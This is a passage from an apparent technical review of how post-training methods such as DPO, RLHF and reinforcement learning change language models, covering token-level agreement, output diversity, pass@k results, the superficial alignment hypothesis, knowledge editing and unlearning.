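| Qwen3-4B, instructions | 50.5% | 52.5% | 60.7% | 63.9% | 59.2% |
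| Qwen3-4B, coding | 64.6% | 67.1% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Training the top half did at least as well as training the whole model in four of the six cases. Some of the differences are within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 11 points for all heads. Training the whole model also used a smaller learning rate, which could have worsened its results.

These results show that training the heads alone can be enough, but not that ordinary training works mainly through them. Shi, Yang and colleagues did not train the MLPs alone for comparison. Training a head can change what it copies as well as where it attends.

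Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. In the direct mode, the prompt ends with an empty reasoning section, which signals that the reasoning is over. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models in this mode on mathematics problems, rewarding right answers. The largest model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, still below the 74% that the original model reached when it reasoned at length. The trained model's answers also became longer, and its activations moved towards those of the reasoning mode.

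A few heads attend strongly to the empty section. Blocking that attention in the 5% of heads where it was strongest moved the original models' activations 66% to 88% of the way to the reasoning mode, while blocking it in random heads had almost no effect. The same heads accounted for much of the change from training. Copying the output of a single head from a trained model into its original version reproduced 37% to 54% of the shift towards the reasoning mode, depending on the model.

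Here reinforcement learning seems to have made the models use an ability they already had, partly through heads that respond to a signal in the prompt. But the training rewarded correct answers rather than preferred ones, and the percentages for single heads measure activations, not accuracy. Copying a head's output, like other activation patching, also can't show whether training changed the head's weights or the information that reached it.

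The evidence for MLPs is at least as direct as the evidence for attention heads. In the toxicity experiments, changes in MLP activations reproduced most or all of DPO's effect, and Chen and colleagues made models safer by using DPO to adjust only a scaling factor for each neuron. None of these studies compared training only the attention heads with training only the MLPs on the same model and preference data.

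## How the distribution of answers changes

Under the strong claim, preference training leaves a model's distribution of answers unchanged. Researchers compare base and trained models by which token each ranks first at each position, how each spreads probability over whole answers, and which answers each can produce given many attempts. Two models can be very similar on one of these measures and very different on another.

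### Agreement token by token

The best-known evidence that little changes comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a Llama 2 chat model, trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts by always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model chose next. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

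The tuned model's tokens that fell outside the base model's top three mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Words with factual content were usually the base model's first choice too. In one example, both models ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first. The two models also differed less as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers came mainly from pretraining.

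However, their method favours agreement between the base and chat models, because the base model always continues text that the chat model has begun and never has to start an answer itself. The method also counts a token as unchanged whether the base model gives it a probability of 0.4 or 0.99. Two models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone gave similar results, so the pattern is not specific to preference training.

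### Why whole answers can still differ

If two models agree on the top token at 77.7% of positions, they disagree at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer. If the positions were independent, the chance that the models agree at all 200 would be 0.777^200, or about 1 in 10^22. Real disagreements cluster, partly because, as *Nudging* (2024) found, they are more common where the base model is uncertain. But a single disagreement can change the rest of an answer. If one model opens with "Sorry" and the other with "Sure", what follows may have little in common.

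The base and trained models can rank the same token first at every position and still assign very different probabilities to a whole answer. Suppose the base model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.9 and the trained model gives each 0.99. A 200-token answer made up of them then has a probability of about 7 in ten billion (0.9^200) under the base model and about 13% (0.99^200) under the trained one.

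Comparing the probabilities of all likely next tokens picks up such differences. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, did this for Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where p and q are the two models' distributions and m is their average. It is zero if the distributions match and at most log 2. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one trained model and more than 98% for another. SFT changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applied Lin and colleagues' method to both kinds of training, adds that many of the tokens SFT shifted concerned what to say and how to present it, and not only how to reason.

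The few tokens that training changes can affect the rest of the answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%. The answers also became almost twice as long. Forcing only the first word to be "Alright" gave an accuracy of 13.2%.

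These results make it harder to separate style from content. Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% of the inserted tokens that changed the text were ordinary content words, often just a different phrasing, and words such as "Wait" made up less than 3%. A fixed rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. Whether a stylistic word helps or harms may therefore depend on where it appears in an argument.

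The gain was also more than a general sharpening of the base model's probabilities. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a sampling method that aims to raise the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and then rescale. On an easier test, the method recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three models. On the competition problems, it did no better overall than always choosing the most likely next token. These results don't rule out every form of sharpening, because the sampler only approximates its target and more of its long answers ended in repetition.

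### Losing the ability to take the other side

A changed default does less harm if users can override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether users can still override the default after a model is trained to favour one point of view. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite values, and the set covers six such contrasts, including individualism versus collectivism. For each contrast, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, which gave twelve runs per model and setting.

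They measured three things on questions left out of training:

- The default is the share of questions on which the model favours the trained side when the prompt mentions neither.
- Steerability is the share on which it follows an instruction to take one side and also follows an instruction to take the other.
- Recognition is the share on which it can tell, for both sides, which action matches a description of that side.

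SFT had the most complete effect. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1, including a further stage in which the researchers trained the model only to match actions to descriptions.

| Measure | Before | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default favours the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

In the RLHF runs, also on Llama 3.1, models favoured the rewarded side by default more often when the anchor was weaker. They did so on 52% of questions with an anchor of 0.2, 69% with 0.05, 90% with 0.02 and 92% with 0.001. Steerability and recognition fell during training at every anchor strength, and fell faster with a weaker anchor. In the DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every strength tested. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with an anchor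 of 2 but fell below 25% with an anchor of 0.05.

A modest majority of the preference labels could have almost the same effect as unanimous labels. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, RLHF with the weakest anchor still moved the default to 93%. With 45% of the labels reversed, it moved the default to 70%.

If training had changed only the default, the models would still have given the other answer when explicitly told to. In multiple choice they usually did not, which counts against the strong claim. But the loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. Another language model rated how well each answer followed its instruction, from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. When told to take the side opposed to its training, Llama scored 5.12 on average after SFT, down from 6.28, so it could still argue for views that it almost never chose in multiple choice.

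The free-text results also qualify the link with training pressure. During RLHF, scores averaged over both instructions fell from 6.28 to between 4.30 and 5.50. Longer training made the drop larger, but a weaker anchor did not. Models trained with an anchor of 0.1 finished at 4.31, while those trained with the weaker anchor of 0.001 finished at 5.38. The multiple-choice scores for RLHF also have a weakness, because they compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, and after training the models gave the two letters together only 13% to 41% of the probability on average. The scores may therefore describe a choice that the models would rarely have expressed in that form.

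The recovery after recognition training took few updates and left the default mostly where SFT had put it. This suggests that SFT had blocked the ability to take the other side without destroying it. But the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be a new skill carried over from recognition to steering. Steerability also does not always rise with recognition. When Dierking and colleagues trained Llama towards one political group's answers to survey questions, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

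All these runs trained a model to favor one side of a single contrast, and the RLHF runs calculated the reward exactly over the two options instead of sampling answers. Ordinary post-training combines many aims, so the losses may differ in size in released chatbots.

### Where variety disappears

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how varied a model's answers were at each stage of ordinary post-training. It used Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. It sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

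| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The DPO row shows the effect of preference training alone, which ranges from slight to substantial. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Think was trained on reasoning from only two other models, and its answers had little variety left when DPO began. Instruct was trained further from Think's SFT checkpoint on data from more sources, which restored some variety, and DPO then removed much of it. The two models' preference data also differed, so the comparison doesn't show what DPO would do from identical starting points.

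Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept 93% of the variety on average without an anchor, so an anchor is not always necessary to preserve variety. However, the models trained this way scored only 50% to 61% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Some variety is lost only because the model stops giving wrong answers. To separate this from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among right answers alone. On one programming test, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained, so most of the drop came from removing errors. The share that remained was 38% on another programming test, 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions.

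The range of ideas can also narrow while the wording becomes more varied. On story-writing prompts, Think's variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An automated judge still preferred Think's stories to those of the base model more than 97% of the time.

Lower variety can affect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One rough sign of confidence is how often a model's repeated answers agree. On grade-school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all alike. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, every model's most common answer was right less often than its single most likely answer. The most common answer tended to be the misconception, so agreement was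 a poor guide to truth. This is only indirect evidence that training harms calibration, since the base model had the same problem.

Suppressing Think's reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 32 points but did not restore the lost variety, so the narrowing doesn't come only from the format of the model's answers.

### Whether many attempts reveal the same abilities

In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, each version of Olmo 3 solved 94% to 97% of the grade-school problems in at least one of 16 attempts, although single-attempt accuracy differed widely between versions. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also distinguish being able to produce a response from producing it reliably. Most of the evidence on this distinction concerns reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program can grade thousands of attempts.

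The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will probably fail in one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Allowing more attempts can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a trained model solves one problem 90% of the time and another never, while its base model solves each 5% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 256 attempts, the trained model still solves only one of the problems, while the base model almost certainly solves both.

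Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better when given few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics and science test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find right answers more efficiently but adds no new reasoning, and can narrow the range of problems it solves.

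A base model might reach a right answer in mathematics by luck or faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand. On a grade-school test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a competition, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

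Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different result by counting an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on mathematics, and another language model graded the reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts the models were given, up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it had no advantage on a test with many physics problems.

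Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a and flawed reasoning with a lower probability b, and that a share s of the model's attempts are sound. The average reward is sa + (1 − s)b. Sound attempts earn (1 − s)(a − b) more than this average and flawed ones earn s(a − b) less, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. The model may have already produced such reasoning before training, and if s is zero, GRPO has no sound attempts to reinforce.

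The two groups disagree about how often base models succeed through sound reasoning, and neither set of checks settles the question. Yue and colleagues checked very few competition problems by hand. Wen and colleagues tested far more answers, but from only one pair of models. Their automated judge was also sometimes inconsistent, which they tried to offset by grading each solution several times.

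Studies from 2026 that grade only the final answer mostly agree with Yue and colleagues about standard training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training corrected a small model's most likely answer on 29 problems, all of which the base model solved within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, while its trained version solved 19 and none of the ten that the base model missed.

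Zhang, Lu and colleagues found the same pattern on their 120 competition problems, but their token replacements add a complication:

| Model and attempts | Base | After reinforcement learning | Base with replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1 | 19.8% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
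| Qwen3-8B, 256 | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

At 256 attempts, the trained model has no advantage over the base model, yet the base model solves more problems than the trained model when some of its tokens come from the trained model. Training therefore taught the model useful choices, but its narrower distribution of answers partly hides their value. This doesn't prove that those choices make new solutions possible. For the smaller model, the assisted base model's lead of about six points over the unaided base model could be due to chance.

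Other kinds of training may extend what a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* leaves open whether much longer training on more varied tasks would do so. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, though this does not necessarily mean the model could solve problems that were previously beyond it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can enable a model to solve problems its base model cannot. Standard training struggles to do this because the model has no successful attempts to learn from on problems it never solves. Most of the published studies use models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't show a limit to what larger training runs can add.

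RLHF also trains a model only on its own answers, but DPO can use preferred answers from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. Their results for reinforcement learning therefore may not hold for every kind of preference training.

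## What post-training adds: easier access, better recall and new facts

Researchers can look for abilities that a base model rarely shows by sampling many answers to one prompt, changing the prompt, or training the model briefly on a few examples. If a changed prompt or a little training brings out an ability, the model probably had most of it already. The superficial alignment hypothesis extends this reasoning to post-training in general.

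### What a thousand examples can do

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to make a base model useful. To test this, they ran SFT on a Llama model with 65 billion weights, using 1,000 examples and no preference training. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 new prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65%.

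This shows that people like the answers of a lightly trained model, but it doesn't measure knowledge. The models also had different pretraining, which could account for part of the result. And Zhou and colleagues don't define the main terms of their hypothesis, so they give no way to decide whether a base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts already has the capability.

Supporters of the hypothesis have also relied on three kinds of evidence that are hard to compare. Some point to how few examples a model needs, others to how few weights have to change, and others to prompts that produce good answers without further training.

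### Measuring the help a model needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all three on one scale. For a task T, such as solving grade-school mathematics problems, let C(T_δ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches an average score of δ. Let C(T_δ | θ) be the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

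I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The hypothesis then says that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

In general, nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches the score, but the length of any program that reaches it is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a small set of extra weights. They counted the script and everything it loaded toward a program's length, except the model and standard software libraries.

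Some of these programs were tiny. The base model of Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of the grade-school problems with a program of 545 bytes, while none of the three base models in the study solved more than 29.6% without help. A 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-weight version's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. About 550 bytes can hold roughly a hundred English words, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic or French.

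The best scores required longer programs. Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score, 67.6%, and one of about 3 megabytes to reach its best score for following instructions. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of all its weights, so the program could have contained a replacement for the whole model, and this result can't show that the base model already had the skill.

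After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved either model's scores. In mathematics, the base version of Olmo 3 7B had needed a program at least 500 times longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easier to reach. But training a model on the contents of a long program would also shorten the program it needs afterwards, whether or not those contents were new to it. The researchers also note that both models' post-training included training data for the two tests, which could explain part of the effect. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of preference training.

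### The critics and the reply

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran SFT on several base models with increasing numbers of examples. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. Accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples.

They also showed that comparing models by judging their whole answers, as was done to support the original hypothesis, can favour the model that is wrong more often. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the grade-school problems after SFT on the 1,000 LIMA examples and 46.5% after SFT on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to these problems 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's 0.24% of the time.

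Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, partly accepts the idea that post-training only brings out a base model's existing potential. He compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, since a team can make the car much faster over a season without replacing the chassis. In one of his examples, new post-training raised a small open model's average test score from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged. But he rejects the idea as a description of current training, because reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the computation and teaches behaviour such as long chains of reasoning. He expects the idea to hold mainly for lighter training.

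Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never required a few examples to produce the best possible score. In their version, the score is part of the claim, so a task can need little information to reach 70% and much more to reach 95%. This answers the objection but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because they set no limit on how long a "short" program can be and no minimum for a "high" score.

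The critics have good evidence that post-training does more than change style, but less evidence that the improvement comes from new knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had.

### How much a new output layer can recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of post-training from the rest. They froze all the layers of a Llama 2 base model and changed only the output matrix W, which turns the final residual stream h into a score for each possible next token:

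scores = (W + ΔW) h

ΔW was trained to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of the Llama 2 chat model. The frozen layers still process any given text exactly as before.

| Test | Base | New output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
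| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score, 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity score, 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new output layer was enough to match the chat model on toxicity and on a test of harmful requests. Across both model sizes, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness.

Changing the output layer can improve a model's mathematics because each word the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. In one example, a customer buys several dozen of three kinds of pastry. The base model added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, the model began with "To find the total cost" and correctly multiplied each price by the quantity, but it then added $204, $160 and $330 incorrectly, getting $894 instead of $694. The chat model got the right total.

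The remaining gap shows that some of the improvement depended on changes before the output layer. Those changes may have added knowledge, or they may have improved the use of information the base model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit "superficial" changes to those a new output layer can make. When they tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy.

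### Finding a fact by searching for it

Some gains in factual accuracy come from searching memory better. Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models what medical codes mean, such as 57.95, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. A model can try to recall the code's meaning directly, or it can first recall that codes beginning with 57 concern the bladder and then rule out the answer options about eyes, joints and the heart.

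They compared instruction-tuned models with related reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They used a plain prompt that asked only for a letter and a structured prompt that told the model to recall the code's place in the classification and then examine each option. The table gives the accuracy of each model's most common answer in three attempts.

| Models | Plain: instruct | Plain: reasoning | Structured: instruct | Structured: reasoning |
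|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 48.2% | 46.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.2% | 64.1% | 63.1% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1% | 77.8% | 71.7% | 79.2% |

The structured prompt describes a procedure but doesn't list what the codes mean, so DeepSeek-V3's rise from 54.1% to 71.7% is good evidence that it already had useful information it wasn't using. The prompt cut the gap with R1 from 23.7 points to 7.5. The remaining gap could come from R1's better searching, greater knowledge or both.

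A model can also answer correctly by elimination, without knowing the exact code. If it knows only that 57 refers to the bladder, it can choose the catheter. Some of the improvement therefore comes from inferring the answer from partial knowledge rather than recalling a stored fact.

Better searching didn't always lead to more correct answers. In a harder test, the models had to find the nearest category that contained two given patent codes. On questions that required at least five steps through the classification, R1 described the steps more accurately than V3 (scoring 0.597 compared with 0.503), but both models chose the right category 67.7% of the time.

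Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah also compared activations in Qwen2.5-32B and models derived from it. The activations had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.92 through most layers for statements such as "code 57.95 refers to urinary catheter replacement", but only 0.65 to 0.73 in the middle layers for questions about the same codes. They conclude that training changed how the models search for facts, not the facts themselves. But a statement already supplies the answer, so its activations could stay similar even if a model could no longer retrieve the fact. The results with different prompts are stronger evidence.

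These reasoning models learned mainly from checkable tasks. The closest evidence about preference training is a comparison of base and instruct models, which measures the effect of all post-training together. With the plain prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored 22.1% before post-training and 37.9% after. The base model did worse than random guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to answer in the required form. With the structured prompt, the model scored 40.4% before post-training and 46.9% after.

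### Teaching new facts with SFT

Post-training can also add facts that a model could not have learned during pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data of Llama 3 8B ended. For each event, they trained the model to answer a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They then asked a follow-up that required another step, such as who that artist's father is. They did this with the base model and with a version they had first trained on older facts to reason in several steps.

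| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after | Follow-up, before | Follow-up, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 65% | 12% | 37% |
| Trained to reason | 32% | 81% | 27% | 55% |

The direct questions were part of the training, so the model could have answered them by memorising the wording. The follow-up questions are a better test, and accuracy on them rose by 25 points in the base model and 28 points in the other model. Since the events were too recent to be in the pretraining data, most of this gain probably came from new information.

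The same experiment also shows a change in access, because learning to reason raised accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 32% before the model had seen any of the news. The model must have guessed the extra answers or worked them out from older knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that learning to reason helps a model absorb new facts, but the two models gained about the same amount from the news itself, and the reasoning model mainly started from a higher accuracy.

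*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) linked SFT on unfamiliar facts to hallucination, or stating falsehoods as if they were true. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same problem. When their models got a follow-up question wrong, they had often recalled the event incorrectly. Training them to reason first made these errors less common but didn't eliminate them. One possible explanation is that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer even when it doesn't know.

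The experiment did not include the released Instruct model because the model refused to answer questions about events after its training data ended. Raising the learning rate to overcome these refusals damaged the model's behaviour. A learned refusal can therefore hide whether a model has picked up a new fact.

### Overwriting a fact with preference pairs

Training on preference pairs can replace a fact in a model without a separate SFT stage. In *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024) used the new fact as the preferred answer and the model's current answer as the rejected one. They generated new rejected answers as the model changed.

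They also adjusted the DPO loss to limit side effects. Suppose a model says Lionel Messi was born in "Rosario, Argentina" and the new answer is "Milan, Italy". Ordinary DPO would make "Argentina" less likely after "Rosario", which could weaken the model's knowledge of where Rosario is. In the adjusted version, the model predicts each rejected token from the preceding part of the new answer. After "Milan", it would probably predict "Italy", so the preferred and rejected tokens are the same and their effects cancel.

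The table gives average scores after 100 consecutive edits. The first column covers the edited questions and their rewordings. The second covers consequences of the new facts, such as reversed relations, and the third measures how well the model retained unrelated knowledge.

| Model | New fact | Consequences | Unrelated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.2% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 91.1% | 37.2% | 43.9% |
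| Llama 2 7B | 92.8% | 52.4% | 50.8% |

Ordinary DPO did about as well after 100 edits but worse after 500. This is direct evidence against the strong claim that preference training changes only what a model retrieves. The models gave the new answers even when questions were reworded, so they had done more than memorise one sentence. However, they often failed to infer what followed from those answers, and many unrelated answers changed. This damage did not show up in Llama 2's average on three general benchmarks, which was 62.8% both before and after 100 edits.

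These experiments differ from ordinary preference training in ways that make overwriting more likely. Rozner and colleagues trained a single layer on one fact at a time, at a learning rate 100 times the original DPO setting. They stopped once the model gave the new answer or after a fixed number of steps. They didn't test whether the old fact remained in the weights, so training may have only made the new answer more likely than the old one without erasing the old fact.

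### When preference pairs help or harm recall

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, separate storing facts from retrieving them. They used 8,819 cases in which a fact had changed over time, so the right answer depended on the period asked about. They first continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on text about these facts, which raised its accuracy from 8.6% to 88.5%. They then ran DPO with a reference answer as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Overall accuracy fell to 73.8%, and accuracy on the new facts fell from 89.2% to 62.0%.

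The problem was that most of the model's own answers were already correct. An automated judge found that the two answers in 85.2% of the pairs agreed on the facts and differed only in style. DPO still lowered the probability of the rejected answer, including the correct fact in it.

Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore reversed the preference in those pairs and weighted them so that the pressure on style would cancel. If two of every five pairs contain a real error and the other three differ only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, so the total pressure towards the reference style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. The difference between right and wrong facts remains. With this change, accuracy rose to 98.2%.

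They attribute the improvement to better retrieval, since ordinary DPO used the same reference answers and made the model worse. This is plausible but not conclusive. The reference answers repeat the facts, so the model could have learned some of them during preference training, and the result comes from a single training run. They also didn't test whether other prompts could recover the answers the model stopped giving after ordinary DPO. The drop could therefore be a loss of stored facts, a failure to retrieve them, or both.

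Preference training can also change how often a model is right by changing how much it says. In *FLAME* (2024), DPO for following instructions produced longer answers with more factual errors, and adding pairs that favoured factual answers made the answers more accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the opposite risk. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so a model trained with DPO can learn to give much shorter answers, and make fewer errors without knowing anything more.

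### When a change in access is a change in knowledge

Yamamoto and Kawahara write the chance of a correct answer as a product:

P(correct) = P(stored) × P(given when asked | stored)

A test score measures only the product of the two factors. To tell them apart, researchers can give the earlier model help that doesn't contain the answer. For example, a single structured prompt that works for many medical codes can't be supplying the meaning of each. If the earlier model then answers correctly, training mainly improved access. If it still fails, the fact may be missing, or the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

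The amount of help matters because a fact can take very few bits. Picking one name out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a 4,358-bit program could contain about 200 such facts. A short program is therefore good evidence that a model already had a broad skill such as arithmetic, but weak evidence that it had already stored a particular name. If the help must contain as much information as the answer, the model has contributed nothing, and I(T_δ; θ) is zero.

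Between these extremes, the answer depends on what "knowing" means. Training that makes a rare correct answer the usual one changes what the model expresses, even if the weights already held the fact. This is as useful as a new fact to someone who asks only once, but much less has changed for someone who can sample thousands of answers or retrain the model.

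## Whether unlearning methods delete knowledge or suppress it

Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose chosen knowledge, such as a person's private details or the text of a copyrighted book. Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have their data deleted, and developers can't afford to retrain a large model from scratch for every request. If knowledge survives training meant to remove it, preference training done for other purposes probably leaves most of it in place too.

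### What unlearning promises

Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. If asked about an author whose biography was in that set, it would probably give a fluent wrong answer, as models do about other people they know nothing about, rather than go silent or write gibberish.

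Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a stricter standard that concerns the weights. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose the date had been 1949. If unlearning removes the date, the weights it leaves behind should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I their mutual information, meaning how much one reveals about the other. A model that has merely learned to give wrong dates could match the behaviour of a retrained model and still fail this standard.

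### NPO keeps the rejected half of DPO

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived an unlearning method, NPO, directly from DPO. They treated each text in the forget set as a rejected answer. Since there was no preferred answer to go with it, they dropped that term from the DPO loss. Averaged over the forget set, this leaves

L = (2/β) E[ log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β) ]

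where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to the unwanted answer, and π_ref is the probability before unlearning.

The older method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse by raising the model's prediction error on the forget set. NPO pushes in the same direction for each example but multiplies the push by

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely:

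| Unwanted answer, compared with before | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times less likely | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 100 times less likely | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| A million times less likely | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

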